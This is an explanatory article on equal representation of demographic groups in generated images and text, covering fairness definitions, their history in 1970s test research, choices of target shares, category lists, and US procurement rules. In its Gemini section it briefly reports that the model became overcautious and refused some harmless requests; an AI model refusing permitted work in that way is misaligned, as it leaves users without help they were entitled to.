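# Equal representation of demographic groups in generated images and text

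## What equal representation means and where the idea comes from

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples its developers trained it on. Most people use these models by writing prompts, which are short requests like "a photo of a doctor". This prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age or race, but the model still has to produce a particular doctor. Over thousands of requests, it will usually produce one kind of doctor more often than another.

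Equal representation is the idea that a fair model shows each group equally often. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) describe it as the more widely used of two common definitions of fairness. The other is that a model should render every group equally well. Researchers in this area often credit the idea of equal representation to Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019), a history of how American researchers judged school and employment tests, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. That paper does not discuss generative models, and it uses the phrase "equal representation" in a different sense.

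### Why a model has group shares

Any collection of photographs can be treated as a sample from a distribution, a rule that gives every possible photograph some probability of appearing. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) describes training as adjusting the numbers inside a model until the model's distribution is close to the one behind the data. Sampling from the model means drawing one item from that learned distribution.

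The mechanics are easiest to see in a generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of image generator that most early fairness papers studied. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) describes a GAN's generator as a fixed function that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a face. The same code always gives the same face, and a new code gives a different one. Newer image generators start from random noise and also take a prompt, while language models generate text a word or word fragment at a time. In these models too, the output is drawn at random from a great many possible ones.

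One can sort a model's possible outputs by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or age that divides the people shown into groups. The group share of women is the total probability of all outputs that show a woman. Every model that depicts people has such shares, whether or not anyone intended them. Nobody can tell from one picture of a male doctor whether a model is fair in this sense, so evaluators have to sample many outputs and count. When Choi and colleagues sampled faces from a GAN trained on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, a gender classifier labelled 67 percent of them female and 33 percent male.

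The GAN that Tan and colleagues examined did not quite reproduce the group shares in its training data, although it was trained to imitate that data. They measured how far the shares in the training photographs and in the GAN's output were from an even split, using a score that is zero when the groups are equal. The output was further from even on all seven attributes they checked. For the split between Black faces and all others, the score rose from 0.576 in the photographs to 0.603 in the output. If the paper used natural logarithms, the share of Black faces fell from about 2.5 percent to about 1.8 percent. This is one model on one dataset, and classifiers did the labelling, but it shows that a model trained to imitate its data can generate a small group even less often than the group appears in that data. The same researchers then brought the shares close to even by changing only how they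 drew the latent codes, which shows that a group's share depends on how someone samples from a model as well as on the model itself.

### Two criteria

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, found no standard names for criteria based on group shares, so they gave them names and a formal definition. In their notation, $Q$ is the distribution of the model's outputs and $P$ is a reference distribution, such as the real data. A function $\psi$ assigns every possible output to exactly one group $a$ in a set of groups $\mathcal{A}$. The share of group $a$ is $\pi_a^Q$ in the model's output and $\pi_a^P$ in the reference, and $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance.

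The model has *equal shares*, within the tolerance, if

$$|\pi_a^Q - \pi_{a'}^Q| \le \delta \quad \text{for every pair of groups } a, a'.$$

It has *matching shares*, within the tolerance, if

$$|\pi_a^Q - \pi_a^P| \le \delta \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Vérine and colleagues call the first "equalized generative odds" and the second "matching generative odds". When $\delta = 0$ and there are $k$ groups, equal shares means that each group's share is exactly $1/k$.

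A model can meet one criterion exactly and fail the other. One of the datasets in the same paper consists of Wikipedia biographies, about 75 percent of them of men and 25 percent of women. A model that writes biographies in those proportions meets matching shares exactly but fails equal shares, because its two group shares differ by 0.5. A model that writes as many biographies of women as of men meets equal shares but misses matching shares by 0.25 for each group. The two criteria are equivalent only when the reference is evenly split.

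The same tolerance $\delta$ has different effects in the two formulas. With two groups and $\delta = 0.1$, equal shares permits a split of 55 to 45, while matching shares against an even reference permits 60 to 40, because each group's share may differ from the reference by 0.1. The effect also depends on the number of groups. With eleven groups and the same tolerance, a model could show ten of them 10 percent of the time each and never show the eleventh, and still count as having equal shares.

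Theoretical work on text also uses the idea of matching shares, under another name. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) defines a representative generator by comparing the group probabilities in its output with the groups' frequencies in the examples it has received. It measures the largest gap for any one group, which is the same test as the second formula above.

Vérine and colleagues call $\psi$ an oracle, but no such oracle is available. A generated doctor has no official record or self-identified gender to check, so evaluators record a perceived attribute, the group that a viewer or a program assigns from appearance, or from the wording if the output is text. The definitions also assign every output to exactly one group, which does not fit a picture of a crowd.

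### What is missing compared with classification

Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels to cases that already exist. For example, a bank's model predicts whether a real applicant will repay a loan. The loan is eventually repaid or not, so the prediction has a correct answer, and an auditor can check whether the model is wrong more often for one group than for another. Equality of opportunity, a well-known criterion, requires the model to accept the same fraction of each group among the people who would succeed. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the people who would fail.

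Neither requirement makes sense for a request for "a doctor". No fact settles whether the doctor in the picture ought to have been a woman, so there are no errors about gender to count. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, concluded that the usual classification measures cannot carry over, because the two kinds of model have different objectives. They proposed to treat fairness in generation as a comparison of two lists of probabilities, the model's group shares and the shares it ought to have. (The name "equalized generative odds" is a little unfortunate in this respect. It sounds like equalized odds, which depends throughout on knowing the right answer.)

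One classification criterion, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), doesn't need a right answer. It requires a classifier to accept the same fraction of each group, whatever the applicants' merits. Teo and Cheung cite statistical parity to justify their target of equal shares, but the criterion equalizes acceptance rates, so if three quarters of the applicants are men, three quarters of those accepted will be men too. Because a generator has no applicants, going from demographic parity to equal shares means assuming, in effect, an applicant pool that was evenly split.

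### The test-fairness criteria of the 1970s

Hutchinson and Mitchell begin their history with the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by employers and by publicly funded universities. Admission and hiring tests immediately came under scrutiny, and between 1966 and 1976 psychologists and statisticians proposed a series of mathematical definitions of a fair test, three of which concern group shares. The paper's main finding is that many of these definitions are identical to ones that computer scientists arrived at independently about forty years later.

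Under Robert Thorndike's 1971 criterion, the number of people a test selects from a group, divided by the number in that group who would succeed, should be the same for every group. This means each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the people who would succeed.

Richard Darlington, in the same year, restated the competing definitions as rules about how strongly a test score may correlate with group membership. Write $\rho_{AR}$ for that correlation, $\rho_{AY}$ for the correlation between group and true performance, and $\rho_{RY}$ for the correlation between score and true performance. His four criteria are

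$$\rho_{AR} = \frac{\rho_{AY}}{\rho_{RY}}, \qquad \rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}, \qquad \rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}\,\rho_{RY}, \qquad \rho_{AR} = 0.$$

The second criterion corresponds to Thorndike's rule. If group and performance correlate at 0.2 and the test and performance correlate at 0.5, the four criteria require a fair test to correlate with group at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively. The fourth, which Darlington introduced but discussed only briefly, is a slightly weaker form of today's demographic parity, because two quantities can have zero correlation without being independent.

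The phrase "equal representation" comes from Hutchinson and Mitchell's summary of Marshall Jones's 1973 work. Jones ranks candidates twice, once by test score and once by how well they actually perform. A test is fair to a group "at position $n$" if the group has the same share of the top $n$ in both rankings. A stricter version, which he called the general standard, requires this at every $n$. Because the criterion compares one group's share across the two rankings, without reference to how any other group fares, Hutchinson and Mitchell class it as non-comparative. They also count Jones among the writers who defined criteria to explore the possibilities, without recommending them.

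An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for 20 jobs. Thirty of the men and 10 of the women would do the job well, and the best 20 applicants are 16 men and 4 women.

| Rule | Whose shares the intake must match | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, at position 20 | the 20 best performers | 16 | 4 |
| Thorndike | everyone who would succeed | 15 | 5 |
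| Demographic parity | all applicants | 12 | 8 |
| Equal shares | none; the groups must be equal | 10 | 10 |

The first three rules each match shares to a different reference population, while the equal-shares rule doesn't use one. In this example, Jones's "equal representation" is the furthest from equal shares.

The United States for a time used something close to Darlington's fourth criterion. In 1981 the federal employment service began reporting each candidate's test result as a percentile within the candidate's own ethnic group, which became known as race-norming. These percentiles are by construction distributed the same way in every group, so the adjusted score carries no information about group membership. The service adopted race-norming without public debate, but a heated debate followed a few years later, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

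### How the citation came about

Researchers applied equal representation to generative models before they linked the idea to Hutchinson and Mitchell's 2019 history. Choi and colleagues scored a model by the distance between its group shares and those of a chosen reference dataset. Formally, this measures matching shares, but in their experiments on faces they used an evenly split reference, so the target was equal shares. In the same year, Tan and colleagues asked whether a model generates each group "with equal probability". Neither paper cites the 2019 history. Teo and Cheung (2021) don't cite it either. They take the even target from those two papers and from a 2018 system called FairGAN, and they cite a survey of fairness in machine learning for statistical parity.

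Teo and Cheung say they wanted an even split for data augmentation, which means producing artificial examples to train other programs. A balanced supply is convenient for that purpose. They add that fairness might instead mean matching the population, for instance the racial make-up of a country. At this stage, equal shares were partly an engineering preference about training data, and hair colour served as an example alongside gender.

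Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung seem to have introduced the citation in December 2022, in *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*. They write that fairness in generative models "is defined as the equal representation" of a sensitive attribute, and they cite Hutchinson and Mitchell directly after the word "representation". Their example is an equal chance of producing male and female samples. They kept the sentence that defines fairness in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2023. In their measurement paper of October that year, Teo and colleagues cite seven works for the same definition, six about generative models and one that is Hutchinson and Mitchell's history of testing.

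By 2026, Vérine and colleagues were giving Hutchinson and Mitchell more credit, writing that they "popularized" the focus on proportions and characterized fairness as equal representation among generated samples. Hutchinson and Mitchell's 2019 paper contains no generated samples. It is unclear how the link arose. The shared phrase may have suggested it, or the first citation may have been meant only as a pointer to a general work on definitions of fairness, which later readers took for the origin of this one. Such slips are common, and this one doesn't affect the later papers' mathematics or experiments. But a reader who follows the reference looking for an argument for equal shares will not find one, so any good argument has to come from elsewhere.

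### What the history does say about the idea

One warning in Hutchinson and Mitchell, that definitions of fairness depend on values, applies to generated images at least as well as to exams. Mathematical work on test fairness nearly stopped after 1976, with no agreement on which definition was right, and several of the people involved had come to think that mathematics could not decide the matter. Robert Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers had to deal with them openly. In the same year, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the competing criteria to different ethical positions, including individualism and proportional representation.

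Darlington had already suggested a way to make the values explicit. He wanted testers to state a number, $k$, for how much predictive accuracy they would give up for greater diversity, and then to look for the test that did best by that standard. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) takes a similar approach to image generators. For prompts that don't specify demographics, it treats fairness as agreement with a target that the evaluator has declared beforehand. An even split is then one possible target, and an evaluator who chooses it has to defend it.

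The other warning is about the groups themselves. Robert Guion complained in 1966 that there were no clear yardsticks for sorting people into "convenient racial categories". Half a century later, Hutchinson and Mitchell still list as open questions whether groups should be discrete categories at all and how to treat combinations of attributes, such as age and skin tone. The practical problem of assigning people to groups is as old as the field. Anne Cleary needed to know students' race to study whether the SAT, the American college entrance test, predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. She used information from an admissions office, a list of Black students from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. Labelling the faces from an image generator also means judging from pictures, but Cleary could in principle have asked the students.

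## Deciding what share each group should have

There are four main options for the target share of each group in a model's output: an equal share, its share of today's population or workforce, its share of the model's training data, or a deliberately larger share if pictures have shown the group too rarely. The choice matters because the same output can count as biased against women under one target and biased in their favour under another.

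### One occupation, four targets

*Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) illustrates the options with pictures of CEOs. Women lead about 10 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A set of ten pictures would therefore include one woman if it matched the workforce, and five if men and women had equal shares. In the paper's example of over-representation, all ten pictures show women, though a milder version could show six or seven.

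Suppose a model shows 20 women in every 100 pictures of a CEO.

| Target | Women required per 100 pictures | Verdict on a model that shows 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 30 too few |
| Workforce (Fortune 500) | 10 | 10 too many |
| Training data | as many as in the training pictures of CEOs | depends on the dataset |
| Over-representation | more than 50 | more than 30 too few |

The training-data figure is available for another occupation, engineers. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, cites a finding by Seshadri and colleagues (2024) that women made up 25 percent of the training images for the prompt "engineer" but only about 10 percent of the output. If women also made up 25 percent of the training images of CEOs, the model in the table would show 5 too few women.

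Even the workforce target varies with the country, year and kind of company, so an evaluator has to choose these before looking up a figure. For example, the Fortune 500 covers very large American companies, but the head of a ten-person firm in Lagos is also a CEO.

### The case for each target

The best argument for using workforce shares is that they are accurate. Someone who looks through a hundred generated CEOs and concludes that half of all CEOs are women has learned something false. Outsiders can also check the target against published statistics, so it depends less on the evaluator's taste. Smith and colleagues report that Naik and Nushi (2023) made this comparison for 43 occupations and found only 8 within five percentage points of the American workforce figures. However, accurate statistics also reflect whom employers excluded in the past. It is also debatable whether a picture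 of one CEO makes any claim about CEOs in general, since the user asked for an illustration rather than an estimate.

Equal shares look most attractive when the request gives no hint about who should appear. The target needs no reference data and doesn't go out of date. It also works for prompts that no labour statistics cover, such as a person with a certain facial expression, and Richter and colleagues note that researchers tend to use an even split in such cases. The moral argument for equal shares is that a generator that repeats today's shares may help to preserve them by influencing what people believe. Smith and colleagues cite studies by Kay and colleagues (2015) and Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) as evidence that pictures can change beliefs about the real make-up of groups, though both studies concern images that people find online rather than generated ones. The same influence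 could also work against equality, because an even split in pictures of CEOs could persuade people that women already hold half of these jobs and that nothing remains to be done.

Training-data shares are a poor ideal, since nobody assembled the training pictures to represent a fair world. They are more useful for detecting skew that the model adds. If women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the data but only 10 percent in the output, the model has added a skew that neither accuracy nor equality can justify. The comparison depends on which training pictures count as pictures of an engineer. If captions tend to mention gender when the engineer is a woman, pictures captioned only "engineer" will contain a smaller share of women than the full set, and the model will have caused less of the drop.

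Deliberate over-representation is the least used standard. Richter and colleagues found no research on image generators that adopts it. They cite Friedrich and colleagues, who suggest that showing a group more often for a limited time, for instance in advertisements, could make people more aware of discrimination. They also mention two philosophical defences of affirmative action that might apply here. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended affirmative action as compensation for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel argued that it contributes to the common good without doing injustice.

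Simple arithmetic strengthens the case, because people see pictures from many sources. Suppose half of the CEO pictures someone sees come from elsewhere, and 10 percent of those show women. The generator would have to show women 90 percent of the time to make the total even. If generated pictures were less than four ninths of the total, even a generator that showed only women would not make the total even. But this target departs furthest from the facts, and because the policy is temporary, someone must decide when to end it.

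### Targets without reasons

Researchers rarely set out arguments like these. Smith and colleagues reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that the fairness targets in them are "largely undefended". They single out audits that analyse embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words and images. Researchers conducting these audits typically aim for equal shares ("demographic parity") without a good justification. Smith and colleagues are equally critical of targets based on workforce statistics, because researchers who use them also assume that matching the statistics is fair. They recommend that researchers state why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it.

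Smith and colleagues don't count how many papers fail to give reasons, so "largely" is their judgement after reading the literature. Richter and colleagues make the same complaint, but Richter and Uhl worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

In their survey, Smith and colleagues also criticize many papers for measuring the distance to a target without specifying how much distance is acceptable. They call this *target fairness*, and reserve *threshold fairness* for work that also sets a tolerance and a rule for passing or failing. They think a target alone is enough for exploratory work, but that anyone who claims to have made a model fair needs a threshold. The two are not always easy to tell apart, and the survey lists Naik and Nushi's study as target fairness in one passage and as threshold fairness in another.

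### What users prefer

One way to choose a target is to ask the people who use these systems. Richter and colleagues recruited 719 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and registered their plan in advance. Participants first answered 15 questions about real proportions in the United States. Six were about the gender of CEOs, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners" (evidently meaning kindergarten teachers). The other nine, such as how many people suffer from depression, were included to hide the study's purpose.

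The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the six categories, with about 120 people in each. Participants saw 11 generated images, each showing ten people in that role, ranging from no women to ten, and said which mix they found appropriate.

In every category, the average answer clearly differed from an even split and leaned the same way as participants' beliefs about reality. Across all categories, 26 percent of participants chose exactly the proportion they had estimated earlier. Only 5 percent chose an even split after estimating an uneven one, and 12 percent wanted the less common gender to be the majority. Another 14 percent wanted all ten people to be of the more common gender, although they knew that reality was more mixed. They may have been thinking of a typical firefighter or nurse rather than the whole group. Answers differed little between women and men,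 or between people who scored low and high on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes.

Richter and colleagues conclude that users prefer "statistical alignment". This seems right as a broad description, but the CEO results fit it less well. Participants estimated on average that 80 percent of CEOs are men, and they preferred images in which about 66 percent are. In ten pictures, that preference means three or four women, compared with two based on their own estimate and one based on the Fortune 500 figure. While 64 percent of participants wanted more women than they believed there were, only 21 percent wanted women to make up half or more. The preferred shares for nurses and terrorists were also significantly closer to an even split than the estimates, while those for firefighters, thieves and kindergarten teachers stayed close to the estimates.

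The regression results support the same conclusion. In the simplest regression, participants whose estimate of the share of men was 10 points higher preferred a share about 7 points higher, whereas perfect matching would give 10. When the researchers controlled for whether men dominate the category and whether it is morally bad, the figure fell to 4.5. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, because participants answered in steps of ten points and may have forgotten their earlier answers.

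These results are good evidence of what people expect. They show that few American users would choose an even split for firefighters, which is useful to a developer who wants to avoid surprising them. They are weaker evidence of what is fair, because people can prefer an unfair arrangement, even one that disadvantages them. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that preferences don't settle what is ethically appropriate. Relying on expectations also risks circularity, because if people learn what CEOs look like partly from pictures, a generator that follows their expectations will reinforce the expectations that justified it.

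The design also limits the conclusion. Participants had just answered questions about real proportions, which may have made them think about accuracy despite the filler questions. They also judged pictures of ten people, whereas someone who asks for a picture of one CEO sees only one person. The study covers only gender, so its findings may not hold for race or age.

### The right target depends on the request

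Google ran into this problem after its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using an image model called Imagen 2. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War received pictures of people of various ethnicities in uniform, and Google switched the feature off about three weeks after adding it. Richter and colleagues call these images morally repellent as well as inaccurate, since the Nazi regime murdered members of the minorities shown.

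Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google's users come from all over the world, he wrote, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting, should get what they asked for. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range but had failed to account for cases that should clearly not show one. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

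The episode is better evidence against applying one target to every request than against diversity in generated images, though critics often treat it as a refutation of the latter. Raghavan defended variety for open prompts, and the images of soldiers don't show that he was wrong. But "a range of people" doesn't specify what share each group should have. Google did not say what shares it had aimed for or how it had tuned the model to reach them, so outsiders could not have checked whether the feature worked as planned, even for an open prompt such as football players.

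For an open prompt such as "a CEO", all four targets are possible. For a historical scene, the right shares are usually those of the time and place, which for some groups means zero. Naming a country narrows the choice of reference population but still leaves a choice. Richter and colleagues describe work by Currie and colleagues, who generated pictures of Australian medical students and compared them with Australian data. The pictures contained too many white men. An even split across every ethnic group in the world would also have been wrong for Australia, but in a different way.

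Medical illustrations need another approach because they are meant to help people recognise a condition. If a textbook shows a rash on different skin colours in proportion to the local population, it may include almost no dark skin, and its readers may then miss the rash on dark-skinned patients. Equal shares, or even over-representation of dark skin, can help readers recognise the rash more accurately. However, an even split between men and women would make no sense in pictures of prostate examinations.

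### Conditional fairness

Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, developed a way to set different requirements for different contexts. They treat a generator as a service that produces one long sequence of images for many users. The evaluator picks a context, such as "successful business leader", and ignores images that don't fit it or in which the sensitive attribute is unrecognisable. The evaluator then sets a limit $\beta$ for each group. The group must appear within the first $\beta$ remaining images, and after each appearance it must appear again within the next $\beta$ images.

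The limit works as a minimum share. A group that appears at least once in every $\beta$ images has a share of at least $1/\beta$. With $k$ groups and the same limit for all, the shares of any two groups can differ by at most

$$1 - \frac{k}{\beta}.$$

That can be very loose. One of the paper's examples has four ethnic groups and a limit of 50, which would let one group fill 94 percent of the images while the others had 2 percent each. But the rule is stricter than equal shares in another respect. If a generator picks men and women independently with equal probability and the limit is five, the chance that five images in a row contain no woman is 1 in 32, so the generator will eventually break the rule. To guarantee compliance, the service has to track what it has shown and intervene when a group is overdue.

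Cheng and colleagues measured the smallest limit that ChatGPT (with the DALL·E 3 image model) and the Chinese system GLM-4 could each meet in sequences of at least 40 images. For gender among successful business leaders, the limit was around 5. An even split would produce about the same result by chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin usually include a run of four or five heads. For "poor person" the limit was between 13 and 20, because women appeared much less often. Some ethnic groups never appeared in some of the sequences for "poor person" and "overweight person". The samples are small and the systems are old, but the result for business leaders evidently didn't carry over to poor people, which is a good reason to state the context with any claim of fairness.

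Smith and colleagues list a 2025 follow-up by the same group among the clearest examples of threshold fairness. The evaluator still has to decide what the limits should be, so someone who favours workforce shares and someone who favours equal shares could both use the method with different limits.

### What governments require

The most direct government intervention is the American executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. In it, he lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harmful effects of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). His first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users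 seek facts and do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", but it does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

A government that buys software for factual work has good reason to insist on accuracy, and the Gemini pictures show that inaccuracy is a real risk. The order is much less clear about prompts like "a CEO", where no fact determines who should appear. Training itself can skew a model's shares, as with the engineers, and a developer who corrects that skew also changes racial or sexual representation. The word "manipulation" fits such a correction poorly, because it suggests that a model has natural shares which developers then distort. The order permits vendors to satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by publishing a model's standing instructions. A vendor that openly declared a target of equal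 shares might therefore comply, though the order doesn't state this.

The later guidance on Trump's order against "woke" AI does not set a share for any group. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" focus of the order but gave few details on how the government would screen for it. In December 2025, Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued the official instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, material for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for a model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. The order defines a language model as one that produces text, so its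 core rules do not cover image generators, even though its opening example is about one. Vought tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable". Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 that named DEI as an example of forbidden dogma. A June draft dropped that example but made the duty stricter, requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality rather than just make commercial efforts towards it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the principles (Will, 2026,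 *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, as Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", using criteria it chooses. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that treats both of the order's principles as mandatory and provides template contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

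Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no group shares for generated pictures. If a developer adjusted a model to comply with a foreign rule, American agencies could ask about it, because Vought's memo lists such changes among the things a vendor may have to disclose.

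## Deciding which groups to count

An evaluator who has chosen equal shares still needs a list of groups, and the target depends on that list. If the groups are White and Asian, each should get 50 percent of the pictures. If the evaluator then splits Asian into South Asian and East Asian, each of the three groups should get a third. The target for White people drops from 50 to 33 percent and the target for Asian people as a whole rises from 50 to 67 percent, so no model can meet both versions of the target.

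The same thing happens with age. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight image generators and sorted the faces into five age bands, three of them below 40. For part of the analysis they merged those three into one "young" category. Under equal shares, people below 40 would get 60 percent of the pictures on the five-band list and 33 percent on the three-band list. (Wei and colleagues compared the faces with the world's population instead, so the merger didn't move their target.)

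Matching population shares avoids this problem because the shares add up. If a country is 60 percent White, 25 percent East Asian and 15 percent South Asian, it is 40 percent Asian, so a model that matches the finer list also matches the coarser one. A model that matches only the coarser list could still leave out South Asians, by reaching 40 percent with East Asians alone. Someone who favours matching shares therefore risks overlooking a group if the list is too coarse. Someone who favours equal shares runs the same risk and also has to defend the choice of list.

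### The lists that researchers use

Researchers often choose categories that their labeller can tell apart. Wei and colleagues started with five racial categories, but their face classifier did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest, so they merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". Nineteen human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97 percent of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

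The merger makes the counts more reliable, but a generator could fill "Others" entirely with Latino faces and never show an Indian one without changing its score. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites research that people perceive the race of Hispanic and Indigenous Americans less consistently than that of Black and White Americans, so Hispanic and Indigenous people are likely to be among the groups merged.

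Other researchers use different racial categories. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Hispanic people their own category and put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders in "Other". In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, a study of image search, Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024) counted Indian people separately and put Latino and Middle Eastern people in "Other". *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has four racial categories and no "Other".

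The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the official American list of racial and ethnic groups. Its 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* has seven minimum categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Pacific Islander, and White.

| List | Number of racial categories | Each category's share if all were equal | Where a Latino face belongs |
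|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | 7 | 14% | its own category |
| Mucher and colleagues | 5 | 20% | its own category |
| Oesterling and colleagues | 5 | 20% | Other |
| Wei and colleagues | 4 | 25% | Others |
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* | 4 | 25% | nowhere |

Even one country's list changes over time. OMB's 1997 standard had five races and a separate question about Hispanic ethnicity, and it counted people of Middle Eastern descent as White. Equal shares across those five races would have given White and Middle Eastern people a combined 20 percent. On the 2024 list, they would get 29 percent. Federal agencies have until September 2029 to switch, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so official statistics will probably use both lists for some years.

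The differences between countries are larger. To estimate the world's racial make-up, Wei and colleagues assigned most countries' populations to a single category, using census figures for mixed countries such as the United States. They put Latin America and the Caribbean under "Others", so Jamaicans are "Others" in the reference population, although a face classifier would presumably label most of them Black. Mucher and colleagues used American data throughout. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest of their three generators from the American figures, partly because it showed many Asian faces. They point out, however, that its output looked more like the world as a whole.

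Some critics object to the lists more fundamentally. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness research reduces race to one variable with a few values and treats the groups as interchangeable, which hides each group's history. The criticism fits equal shares quite well, because swapping the names of two groups leaves the formula unchanged. But evaluators can't simply stop using categories. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that systems that ignore race reproduce existing inequality, while systems that use it rely on categories that are themselves unequal.

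### People who don't fit one category

The formal definition of equal shares puts every output into exactly one group, but the current US standard asks a single question about race and ethnicity and lets people give several answers (OMB, 2024). An evaluator who wants to assign more than one group to a generated face that looks both Black and Asian can do so in several ways, none of which is neutral.

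One way to count a mixed-race face is to add a "mixed" category. If the list already has White, Black and Asian, each category's target falls from 33 to 25 percent, and mixed people should appear as often as people counted only as Black. Another way is to count the face in both groups, which makes the shares add up to more than 100 percent. If a tenth of the pictures count twice, three equal groups would have about 37 percent each. An evaluator can still check whether the groups have equal shares, but the target is no longer one divided by the number of groups.

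Gender raises the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues used a classifier that recognises only male and female faces. They argue that generated people have no gender identity, so the classifier measures only how a model depicts gender. This is reasonable, but the count can't show whether non-binary people ever appear. Adding a third category would cut the targets for men and women to a third each. The target for non-binary people would also be hard to meet, because they have no common appearance and a model could make them recognisable only by relying on a stereotype.

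### Rebuilding a face from a blurred picture

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) looked for a definition of fairness that doesn't depend on which groups are counted. They studied programs that make a sharp picture from a tiny, blurred one. One such program, PULSE, had become notorious for turning a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Unlike a request for "a doctor", this task has a right answer, because the original photograph showed a real person.

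Write $x^*$ for the original picture, $y$ for the blurred version and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction. *Representation demographic parity* requires the success rate

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid x^* \in c_i)$$

to be the same for every group $c_i$. If 80 percent of White people come back as White, then 80 percent of Asian people must come back as Asian. *Proportional representation* requires

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i) \quad \text{for every group } c_i,$$

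which is matching shares with the people in the original photographs as the reference. *Conditional proportional representation* applies the same rule to each blurred picture separately:

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid y) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i \mid y) \quad \text{for every } c_i \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose that 30 percent of the people whose photographs would produce a particular blurred image are women. Given that blurred image, the program should return a woman 30 percent of the time. For an image generator that works from text, the prompt replaces the blurred image, and the rule is that each group's share of the images generated for a prompt should match its share of the people who fit that prompt.

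Whether a program satisfies representation demographic parity depends on the list of groups. Suppose a program that restores blurred photos returns 80 percent of White people as White, 80 percent of South Asians as South Asian and 80 percent of East Asians as East Asian. It is fair on this three-group list. But if it returns half of the remaining South Asians as East Asian, and half of the remaining East Asians as South Asian, then it returns 90 percent of Asians as Asian. On a list with only White and Asian groups, it is unfair to White people, whose rate is 80 percent. The program can be fair on both lists only if it never confuses South Asians with East Asians, which is impossible when the blur has removed the difference between them.

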